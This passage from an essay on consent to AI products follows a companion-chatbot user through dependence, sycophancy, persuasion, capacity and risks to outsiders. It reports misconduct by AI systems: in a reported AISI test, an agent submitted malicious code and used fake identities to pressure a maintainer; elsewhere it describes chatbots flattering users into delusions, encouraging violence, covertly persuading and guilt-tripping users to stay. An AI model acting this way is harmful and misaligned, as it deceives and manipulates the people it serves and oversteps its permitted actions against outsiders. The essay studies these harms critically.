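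The GDPR governs the use of personal data, and the Illinois definition governs what therapists do with AI, so neither was written for Ana's case. Neither provides that a person who consents in the right form has accepted a risk of injury. But if we borrow the Illinois definition as a test, accepting the terms and closing the warning both fail it. Her use of the switch may pass, depending on how the company designed it.

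| Condition | What it rules out | What it means for Ana's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default | Counting people who never noticed a setting as having chosen it | The interruptions stay on until she acts |
| Separate | Bundling the choice with the terms or a subscription | It has its own switch |
| Specific | A vague name that could cover anything | The page lists the messages that will stop |
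| Timely | Asking long before the choice matters, or in the middle of a crisis | The company asks when she can think about it, and asks again later |
| Refusable without penalty | Making the ordinary version worse to push people out of it | The standard interruptions are not so frequent that anyone would switch them off |
| Reversible | A choice that is hard to undo | She can turn the messages back on just as easily |

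Being able to reverse her choice protects Ana less than it seems to. She can switch the setting back in a second, but if she has become dependent by then, she may not want to, and doing so won't undo the dependence. This is a reason for the company to ask her again after a few weeks instead of leaving it to her to reconsider.

An opt-in could meet all of these conditions and still confuse her. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support rated hypothetical privacy controls. One control would have run the AI on the user's own device. Many participants did not understand it, and one thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device.

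Control can also encourage the behavior that creates the risk. The participants said that being able to delete their conversations would make them more willing to use a chatbot for emotional support, even though many doubted that deletion would remove everything. They were only predicting how they would use imaginary products, but the same paper cites earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people with more control over their data disclosed more and could end up more exposed. Safety settings might have a similar effect if Ana turns the interruptions off more readily because she knows she can turn them back on.

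A setting can also work as a warning. Some people had never considered that a company might train its AI on their conversations until they read about a control for opting out. The control made them feel less protected than a delete button did, but it arguably left them better informed.

### Treating adults as adults

AI makers already give users some say over risks to themselves. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should consider whether a possible harm would fall only on people who have consented to it. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean toward autonomy. A user can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when she talks about personal struggles, as long as nothing indicates she is at risk. Consent is one of several considerations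 in how Claude should behave, and Anthropic does not present it as releasing the company from any responsibility.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company's internal phrase was "treat our adult users like adults", which meant giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. The next month he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI then postponed the launch.

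There is a good case for such modes. Adults may climb mountains, drink and read disturbing novels without having to show that these choices are wise. Protective messages also have drawbacks for everyone who sees them. Ana finds hers patronizing, and if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, a badly timed message could make a lonely user feel worse. The company can't know which users a message helps, but Ana at least knows how it affects her. Denying her the choice because other people might misuse it treats her as less capable than she is.

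But an age check shows only that someone is an adult, not that she understands the mode or is well enough on a given night to decide about it. People may also choose a mode for reasons that have little to do with its risks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most participants who had a choice picked a flattering chatbot over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because its advice was better. Wanting that isn't foolish, but it isn't the same as deciding to accept the risks. The company isn't neutral either if it earns more when people talk for longer.

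These objections are much weaker against some modes than others. Someone who turns on swearing or explicit fiction sees at once what she has asked for, and can turn it off if she dislikes it. Removing safety messages is different because she decides while her judgment is sound, but the messages are meant for a time when it may not be. Anthropic's proviso about signs of risk is a sensible answer to this problem. Ana's company could likewise drop the routine suggestions to take a break, as she asked, but still offer the crisis line if she began to write about suicide.

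## Consent when the AI system affects the user's judgment

Ana's consent to using a companion chatbot seems acceptable in large part because she can stop whenever she likes. Medical researchers rely on the same safeguard when they tell participants that they may leave a trial at any time. This safeguard protects only people who can notice a reason to leave and act on it. A blood-pressure drug seldom affects either ability, but a companion chatbot might affect both, because Ana talks to it every evening, sometimes about whether she should talk to it less. Even if her consent was valid when she started, her continued use three months later may be partly an effect of the product.

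### Coercion, manipulation, dependence and argument

Coercion works through a threat. Suppose the company that runs Ana's AI companion said it would erase the companion's memory of her unless she moved to a more expensive plan. Whether this is coercion or just a price rise depends on whether she has any claim to the memory, but the pressure could be severe. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025) describes what happened when the companion service Replika ended erotic conversations in 2023. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for those whose relationships predated the change. Nobody had threatened these users, but their reaction showed how much pressure a threat would put on them.

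Manipulation has no agreed definition. Thomas Douglas's account of mental interference suggests a workable one: influence through a process that doesn't respond to reasons. If Ana types "goodnight" and the companion replies that it will be lonely without her, the reply influences her through her kindness, without giving her a good reason to stay up.

Dependence is a condition of the user, not an act by someone else, and it can develop without anyone intending it. It doesn't invalidate consent by itself, since people also depend on their spouses and on coffee. It becomes a problem for consent when a user can't stop even though she wants to, or would want to if she saw her situation clearly.

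The size of a change in a user's behavior is a poor guide to whether it undermines consent, because ordinary influence, such as a good argument, can also change behavior. If the companion pointed out that Ana sleeps badly after late conversations, and she cut down on them as a result, it would have changed her behavior without wronging her.

### Wanting more while liking it less

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the experiment lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. The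 regression coefficient for time spent was 0.10 for dependence, on a five-point scale, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale.

But participants chose how long to talk, so growing dependence may have led to longer conversations rather than the reverse. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than those with text. That comparison may make the voice look better than it should, because the voice also kept people talking longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4.

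Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behavior instead. They adjusted a model's internal activity to produce versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

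In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future, without improving their emotional or social health. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in addiction people can want something without liking it.

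Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over the month, they liked the chatbot less but became sadder to part from it. About a quarter of people would have fit this pattern if both feelings had drifted up or down at random, so the comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

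Feeling a little sadder at the end of a conversation is very different from being unable to stop, which interviews capture more closely. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) followed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants said the relationship felt like a drug they could not quit, but they also reported better well-being and new social skills. Questionnaires may not measure dependence well, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of dependence did not match some existing scales, particularly those based on time spent.

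Many people can stop using AI assistants for a while if someone pays them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. However, the study included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who could not face stopping. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Still, the result suggests that using AI assistants can harm people's social lives in ways they would find hard to detect if they never took a break.

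### Agreement that feeds a false belief

A user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot is helping her to think clearly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested how accurate it remained when a user kept pressing a wrong answer. It was right 82% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when instructed to agree and validate. Yet people who discussed policies or drafted emails with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but that part of the study had only 200 people and could have missed a moderate difference.

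In a few users, a chatbot's agreement may contribute to delusions, which are fixed beliefs that survive contrary evidence. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns more certain, which makes further affirmation more likely. Two of them have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics. They also ran 300 conversations between two copies of an OpenAI model, one playing the user and the other the chatbot, and found that paranoia in each copy's messages increased paranoia in the other's. This experiment shows how the model tends to respond, but not what happens in a patient's mind.

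For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had reportedly been psychologically harmed by their chatbot use. They labeled the messages with a language model and checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

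The researchers sought out people who had been harmed, so these percentages can't be applied to ordinary users. They also can't establish that flattery caused the delusions. Conversations tended to last much longer after messages expressing romance or affection, but people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to express affection.

Severe cases seem to be rare. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a summary of the study on a Korean blog, reports that the clinicians judged chatbot use to have worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%. In 18 cases the chatbot had amplified distorted beliefs the patient already held, and in three it seemed to have set off symptoms in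 someone who had none. The true number may be higher, because chatbot use may go unrecorded unless a clinician asks about it.

### Open and covert persuasion

AI can now be more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had both argue for policies. AI shifted people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. In a separate test, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by 6.6 pence.

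The AI system's advantage in argument disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, which suggests that it had won largely by making more claims. Most of the effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

These people had signed up for a study and sat through a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot and, for eight weeks, secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

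| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

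The one-point shift could easily be chance. Covert persuasion failed partly because there were few opportunities for it, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the argument. But those who did shifted only slightly more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. The two studies are therefore compatible, since AI can be very persuasive in sustained discussions, but people seldom have them.

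In terms of consent, the covert chatbot is more objectionable, even though it had almost no effect. The open one was far more persuasive, but people could see what it was doing and argue back. But openness doesn't guarantee that people are responding to good reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

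Ana would also lack a protection that participants in the covert experiment had. Universal basic income seldom comes up in everyday conversation, so the AI had few chances to influence them, whereas Ana's relationship with the companion can come up every evening.

### Whether knowledge stops the pull

Berzuk and colleagues argue that even a well-informed user may be unable to give meaningful consent to interacting with a social robot, a machine that imitates human or animal behavior. People respond instinctively to faces, voices and lifelike movement. Infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults attribute feelings to moving shapes. These reactions don't depend on believing that the machine is alive, so correcting that belief may not remove them. Filmgoers similarly become attached to characters they know are fictional. In one experiment, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when its script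 suited their cultural background.

This shows that knowledge may not remove a feeling, but it doesn't show that people are unable to act against that feeling. People who cry at a film still go home afterward, and the people who helped the robot for longer did eventually stop. Berzuk and colleagues also say that physical robots provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so their argument is weaker for chatbots.

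Knowing about AI persuasion can also make users less susceptible to it. In Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning that AI can be instructed to persuade reduced the AI's effect on political opinions by 48%. About half of the effect remained, however, and warnings may be less effective against attachment to an AI.

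The argument is stronger as a point about timing. When Ana signed up, she could know that people become attached to AI companions, but not how attached she would become. By the time she finds out, the attachment may be influencing her decision.

### Therapy, retreats and gambling

We don't normally think consent to an experience is invalid because the experience changes someone in ways she couldn't predict. A therapy patient may grow attached to her therapist and come to see her marriage differently. Someone who goes on a ten-day religious retreat may return with a new faith. Neither could have known beforehand what she would want afterward. If such changes made consent invalid, adults could not consent to much that they value.

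But these activities also protect the people who enter them. A good therapist answers to a professional body and helps the patient reach the point of no longer needing her. The retreat ends on the tenth day, and the guest goes home to people who knew her before. Ana's companion has no end date, and its maker may earn more if she stays. Even if guests had signed up gladly, we would worry about a retreat that charged by the month and had no end date, especially if they gradually stopped seeing their families.

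Gambling is a closer comparison. A gambler may know the odds and keep betting after she stops enjoying it, much as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. We usually treat her bets as binding. Yet many countries let gamblers bar themselves from casinos, and a casino that sends free credit to someone it knows is trying to quit treats her badly even if each bet is valid. Ana's consent might likewise be valid despite her attachment, but the company would still wrong her by exploiting signs that she wanted to leave.

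### Capacity that comes and goes

We normally presume that adults have the capacity to consent, but they can lose it within weeks. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He came to believe he could predict the stock market and that his method would protect Europe from American tariffs, and the chatbot consistently reinforced this belief. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he was free of symptoms and working full-time.

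This case shows that consent given at sign-up may not cover later conversations, though one case cannot prove that the chatbot caused the illness. The man presumably had the capacity to consent when he signed up. By the eighth week, he probably could not weigh whether to continue the conversations, though he may still have been able to make simpler decisions.

Recovery may not last, either. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report, describes a woman whose delusions resolved with treatment but returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued her immersive chatbot use.

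A chatbot can also discourage users from listening to people who might help them withdraw consent. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a manic patient whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. People who are becoming ill often need someone else to point it out, and the chatbot seems to have undermined the doctors who did.

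A company cannot reliably judge capacity from a transcript. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article by clinicians and researchers, points out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. So when someone writes that she wants to die, the company should offer help without first deciding whether she can make her own choices.

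Children's capacity to consent develops gradually. A sixteen-year-old can decide to use a chatbot for homework, but she may not be able to consent to a serious risk of dependence. A parent's permission only partly makes up for this, because the parent doesn't take part in the conversations and may not notice when something goes wrong. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that children regard robots as friends and tell them secrets they would not tell an adult. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to lost sleep and social withdrawal.

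### Time limits and renewed consent

A limit on session length could help with long, escalating conversations. Microsoft capped sessions with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after finding that long ones were more likely to go off course, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. But a limit might do little to prevent attachment, since Kirk and colleagues' participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot even though they used it for only five to ten minutes a day. Sudden endings may also do harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that patients who end psychotherapy prematurely tend to do worse, and compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. This is a reason to warn users before a session ends, and to direct a user in crisis to a person instead of just ending the session.

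Asking Ana to renew her consent would help only if the question could reveal a problem. A dependent user will probably say yes if asked whether she wants to continue. Asking whether she is sleeping less, seeing fewer friends or finding it harder to stop would be more useful. The request should appear on a plain settings page rather than come from the companion, whose requests she may find hard to refuse.

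The company could also suggest that she take a two-week break from the companion before she answers, so that she can compare her life with and without it. If she could not manage two weeks, she would have learned that she finds it hard to stop, which is important to know when she answers. Nobody has tested this as a way of renewing consent, and some users might find the break distressing, so it should be voluntary.

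### When a later refusal should override an earlier wish

A later refusal should normally override earlier consent. If Ana asks for her safety interruptions back, the company no longer has permission to withhold them, whatever state she is in. Dougherty thinks a person needs to know less to refuse than to consent, and restoring the messages would do her little harm even if she were confused.

Deciding what to do is harder when Ana refuses a protection she requested earlier. Suppose that in a good month she tells the company to lock her out from midnight until seven if she has stayed up past two with the companion on three nights in a row, and to ignore her if she objects at the time. On the fourth night, she objects. Ulysses gave similar instructions when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

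The company should follow her earlier wish that night because she foresaw this objection, chose a trigger that the company can check without diagnosing her, and will get access back in the morning. If she cancels the arrangement at noon after a night's sleep, the company should accept her decision, even if it suspects that she is dependent.

An instruction to remove protection deserves less weight. Suppose Ana told the company never to show her a crisis line again, no matter what she wrote. Following that instruction could lead to her death, while ignoring it would at worst annoy her. An instruction to contact her sister falls in between. Contacting her sister would reveal private matters, so the company needs Ana's permission, and if Ana calmly refuses at the time, the company should not make contact unless her life appears to be in danger.

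Advance instructions will also miss many of the people who need them most. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases in the Vanderbilt study involved a first episode of psychosis. Most of these patients would have had little reason to plan for an illness they had never had, so protections for people in crisis have to work for users who haven't requested them in advance.

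Sometimes a person's wishes change permanently. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that receiving emotional support from AI shifts people's later preferences toward AI and away from other people. Suppose that after a year Ana calmly says she prefers her companion to dating, which would have appalled her when she signed up. Her earlier view doesn't automatically carry more weight, since people who marry or convert to a religion also come to want things they once did not. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants became less interested in human partners but more confident about waiting for one who would treat them well. A fairer test is whether Ana still prefers the companion after learning how its design encouraged her attachment and spending some time without it.

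## Unknown risks and risks to other people

Someone could have warned Ana about dependence before she signed up. But AI products also carry risks that nobody, including the maker, can describe yet. Some of these risks affect people who never used the product.

### Agreeing to a danger nobody can describe

People who join early drug trials consent to unknown dangers. Animal tests may have suggested some side effects of the vaccine in Miguel's phase 1 trial, but researchers run such trials largely to find out whether a drug is safe in people. Honest researchers therefore state in the consent form that the drug could cause unforeseen harm. Bromwich and Millum think a participant can validly consent on those terms, because the researcher has told him everything relevant that she knows.

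Dougherty's account makes this harder because it requires at least a rough idea of how likely and how serious a danger is, and nobody can give Miguel that for a danger nobody has thought of. But he can know how the researchers will deal with surprises. They usually start with a low dose in a few people, watch them closely, and stop if something goes wrong. If he also knows that the worst outcome could be death, he knows enough to decide whether to take part.

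New consumer technology rarely arrives with these safeguards. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, asks why Apple could launch the iPhone without the years of trials that regulators would have demanded of a cancer drug. The question comes from *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015), which treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Van de Poel argues that researchers in clinical trials usually know the possible effects of a treatment, even if they can't say how likely each one is. With a new technology, however, the information a rational person would need before consenting may not exist.

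A company that doesn't know the risks can still say so. It could tell Ana, "We released this feature last month, and we don't know how it affects people who use it every day." She would then know that she was among the first to try it, which she couldn't learn from the phrase "at your sole risk." To give her something closer to Miguel's protection, the company would also have to release the feature to a small group, look for signs of harm, and be ready to withdraw it.

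### Systems that nobody can explain

Not knowing how something works is different from not knowing what it does to people. Psychiatrists can't fully explain how lithium steadies mood, but patients can consent to taking it because doctors know its benefits and side effects well.

Some critics argue that opaque ("black-box") AI undermines patients' informed consent. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, would instead judge a medical AI tool by the risks of introducing it. They score a harm by multiplying its probability, its severity and the uncertainty of those estimates. Uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose experts think a tool has a 2% chance of causing a harm rated 10 for severity. If they are fully confident, the score is 0.02 × 10 × 1 = 0.2. If their confidence is 0.5, the uncertainty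 is 2 and the score doubles to 0.4.

Under their scheme, a hospital could use a minimal-risk tool with little oversight beyond monitoring its output. A high-risk tool would count as experimental and need approval from a research ethics committee. The hospital's last step is to consider whether patients must consent to the tool's use.

This is a sensible way to treat dangers that experts can name but don't understand well. But nobody can score harms they haven't thought of, so monitoring matters more than scoring for those harms.

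### Products that change after the user agrees

The vaccine in Miguel's trial should be the same one he agreed to take, but an AI product may change many times after a user accepts the terms.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a similar gap between what people agree to when they let developers train a generative system on their data and what the system later does. A voice actor might let a company use her recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model could then imitate her endorsing a politician or delivering hate speech. Developers also keep retraining and adjusting their models, so what the system does matches her permission less and less. She can't effectively withdraw that permission either, because removing her influence from a trained model is very hard.

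Pistilli and Trevelin's conclusion that informed consent becomes impossible in these conditions seems too strong. The actor gave valid consent to audiobooks, but the company lacks her permission for anything else.

Ana's consent has similar limits, though she is in a better position than the actor because she can stop using the product. She knows that companies update software, so she has probably accepted bug fixes and redesigned menus. But suppose an update lets the companion message her first whenever she has been away for a day. This creates a new danger that the company can easily foresee, so it should ask for her consent again. A clause in the original terms allowing "changes to the service" would not be enough, because she had no reason to think it covered a change like this one.

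### What other people have not agreed to

Now take the man whose chatbot agreed with him every evening that his neighbors were spying on him. Suppose he attacks one of them. Even if he had understood and accepted every risk of using the chatbot, the neighbor's complaint against its maker would be no weaker. The reasoning is short:

1. A person's consent waives only claims that he holds himself.
2. Other people hold their own claims against being endangered.
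3. So a user's consent leaves other people's claims intact.

A user's consent cannot authorize risks to other people, because consent releases someone only from duties owed to the person who gives it. A patient, for example, can release her doctor only from the duties he owes her. Parents can consent for their young children, but that authority comes from their responsibility for the children, and they are supposed to use it for the children's good. A chatbot user has no such authority over his neighbors.

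The argument also applies when the third party is close at hand, such as a passenger in a car. Suppose a driver switches on an experimental self-driving mode and accepts several screens of warnings. His passenger has accepted the ordinary dangers of a car ride, but not the dangers of a mode she doesn't know is on. If he tells her about it and she is happy to continue, she waives her own claim, but a cyclist in the next lane has no chance to accept or refuse the risk.

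Family members are a harder case because people can be hurt without being wronged. Ana's sister may be sad that Ana no longer calls, but she has no right to Ana's time, so the company doesn't wrong her by selling something Ana prefers. The sister has a stronger complaint if Ana tells the companion about the sister's medical history and the company uses it for advertising. Claim 2 therefore covers only certain kinds of harm, and physical danger is the clearest example.

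### Violence and a test that reached outsiders

Several lawsuits against OpenAI involve physical harm to people who had not consented to any risk. In February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for planning an attack about eight months before the shooting, and that company leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to tell the police. The company deactivated the account, but she opened another.

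OpenAI's chief executive has apologized for not reporting the account. Its chief strategy officer says it is "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritize safety. The province has also sued, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

Other suits concern a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the gunman on the place, time and weapon (Fortune, 2026). The widow of one of the dead is suing OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing. OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a Florida suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

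Neither argument depends on what the gunman agreed to. However the courts rule on liability, his acceptance of the terms could at most release OpenAI from duties it owed to him. The people he shot had not accepted the terms and had no setting they could turn off.

In another case, nobody intended to hurt anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

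AISI had chosen to give the agents access to the open internet and to disable the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which it could do as a trusted testing partner. Neither the maintainer nor GitHub, where the agent submitted the code, had agreed to take part in the test. AISI notified GitHub only after the event, and then worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted.

A maintainer who invites code from strangers knows that some of it will be bad, just as a shopkeeper knows that some customers steal. That knowledge isn't permission to send malicious code, let alone to deceive the maintainer into approving it.

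AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It did not expect the agents to act against real people, so the testers could not have warned the maintainer of the danger he faced, even if they had asked for his consent.

### The small risks everyone imposes

Claim 2 is too strong if it gives people a right against every risk, however small. Driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, and deep-frying food in an apartment slightly endangers the family upstairs. Everyday activities like these would be impractical if they required permission from everyone put at risk.

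If people have claims only against risks above a certain size, whether they have a claim depends on whose conduct we are judging. A risk can be negligible for each user to impose but serious for the company. As a made-up example, suppose one chatbot conversation in a billion leads to a stranger's death. No single user needs to worry about so small a chance, but a company whose chatbot has a billion conversations a day should expect about 365 such deaths a year.

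Cars kill many strangers every year, and we accept driving anyway. Most of the people drivers endanger also benefit from roads, and governments require drivers to pass a test, carry insurance and obey speed limits. A risk is harder to justify if it falls on people who gain nothing from it, or if whoever creates it could easily reduce it.

By these standards, a dinner guest has little to complain about if a chatbot's recipe gives her mild indigestion, but the maintainer has a stronger complaint. AISI says it uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind, so the precaution was evidently feasible, even if it makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

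What a company knows about a user also matters. The average ChatGPT user poses almost no danger to anyone, so a company could reasonably decline to investigate every user. But if the Tumbler Ridge allegations are true, OpenAI had specific evidence about one user, and the low average risk no longer justified ignoring the danger she posed.

### Why asking everyone does not work

If a risk to other people is too large to impose without their permission, asking for it may not solve the problem. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, observes that bioethics writers had generally treated an action as acceptable only with the informed consent of those affected, and argues that consent provides only limited justification. When a technology affects whole populations, it may also be impossible to get everyone's consent.

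The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't transfer from medicine to risks that many people share. A doctor knows who her patient is, but nobody can list everyone a chemical plant might harm. A patient can also refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it. If each of the plant's neighbors had the same right of refusal, any one of them could block the plant for the whole town. His most important objection is that asking for consent presents people with a finished plan to accept or reject, when they should help shape the plan and its alternatives.

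He accepted that consent might still work between a company and its individual customers or employees, so his argument doesn't rule out Ana's consent to risks to herself. The argument is also weaker when the people at risk are few and identifiable. The driver can ask his passenger for consent, and researchers studying how agents behave toward real software projects can look for maintainers willing to volunteer.

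Martin and Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, tried to preserve the consent requirement by letting a representative group agree on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel points out that they don't say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member can still block the project. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented, and it is doubtful that the arrangement should be called "informed consent".

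Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with 16 conditions for acceptable experiments with new technology, which he derives from the main principles of medical ethics. The right-hand column below applies them to Ana's companion.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | What they might require of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience | Test new features with volunteers, release them in stages, and look for signs of dependence |
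| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Say who can withdraw a feature that causes harm |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw | Tell users which effects are unknown, and let them leave easily |
| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share dangers and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Keep children away from the riskiest features, and pay for harm it can't undo |

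Approval by a democratic body takes the place of each person's consent, and several of the other conditions protect individuals from a majority willing to sacrifice them. Monitoring and gradual release are especially useful against unknown dangers because they limit how many people get hurt before anyone notices the harm.

The requirement of social benefit is weaker. Almost any popular product could meet van de Poel's standard, which doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the risks because nobody knows enough about a new technology to compare them. The right to withdraw also protects Ana better than it protects outsiders such as the maintainer, who could not withdraw from a test he had never heard of. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work. Employees may be in a difficult position too if their employer introduces AI, because they might have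 to give up their jobs to avoid it.

### Harm to oneself

Consent has limits even when nobody else is at risk. The Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But the code also requires researchers to avoid death and disabling injury, as van de Poel's comparison of research codes shows. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, physicians remain responsible for the health of participants who have consented.

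English criminal law also limits what consent can authorize. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the convictions of a group of men who had injured one another during sadomasochistic sex. All had consented, and none had needed medical treatment. The judges held, by three votes to two, that consent is no defense to causing actual bodily harm unless a recognized exception applies, such as surgery, tattooing or organized sport.

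Boxing is one of the exceptions, although boxers try to knock each other unconscious and sometimes cause permanent brain damage, so the amount of harm can't explain how the judges decided which injuries people could consent to. Lord Mustill, who dissented, thought boxing was lawful simply because society chooses to tolerate it. That makes *Brown* a poor guide to which injuries people should be free to accept. But the case does show that a court may refuse to recognize an adult's consent even when nobody doubts he gave it.

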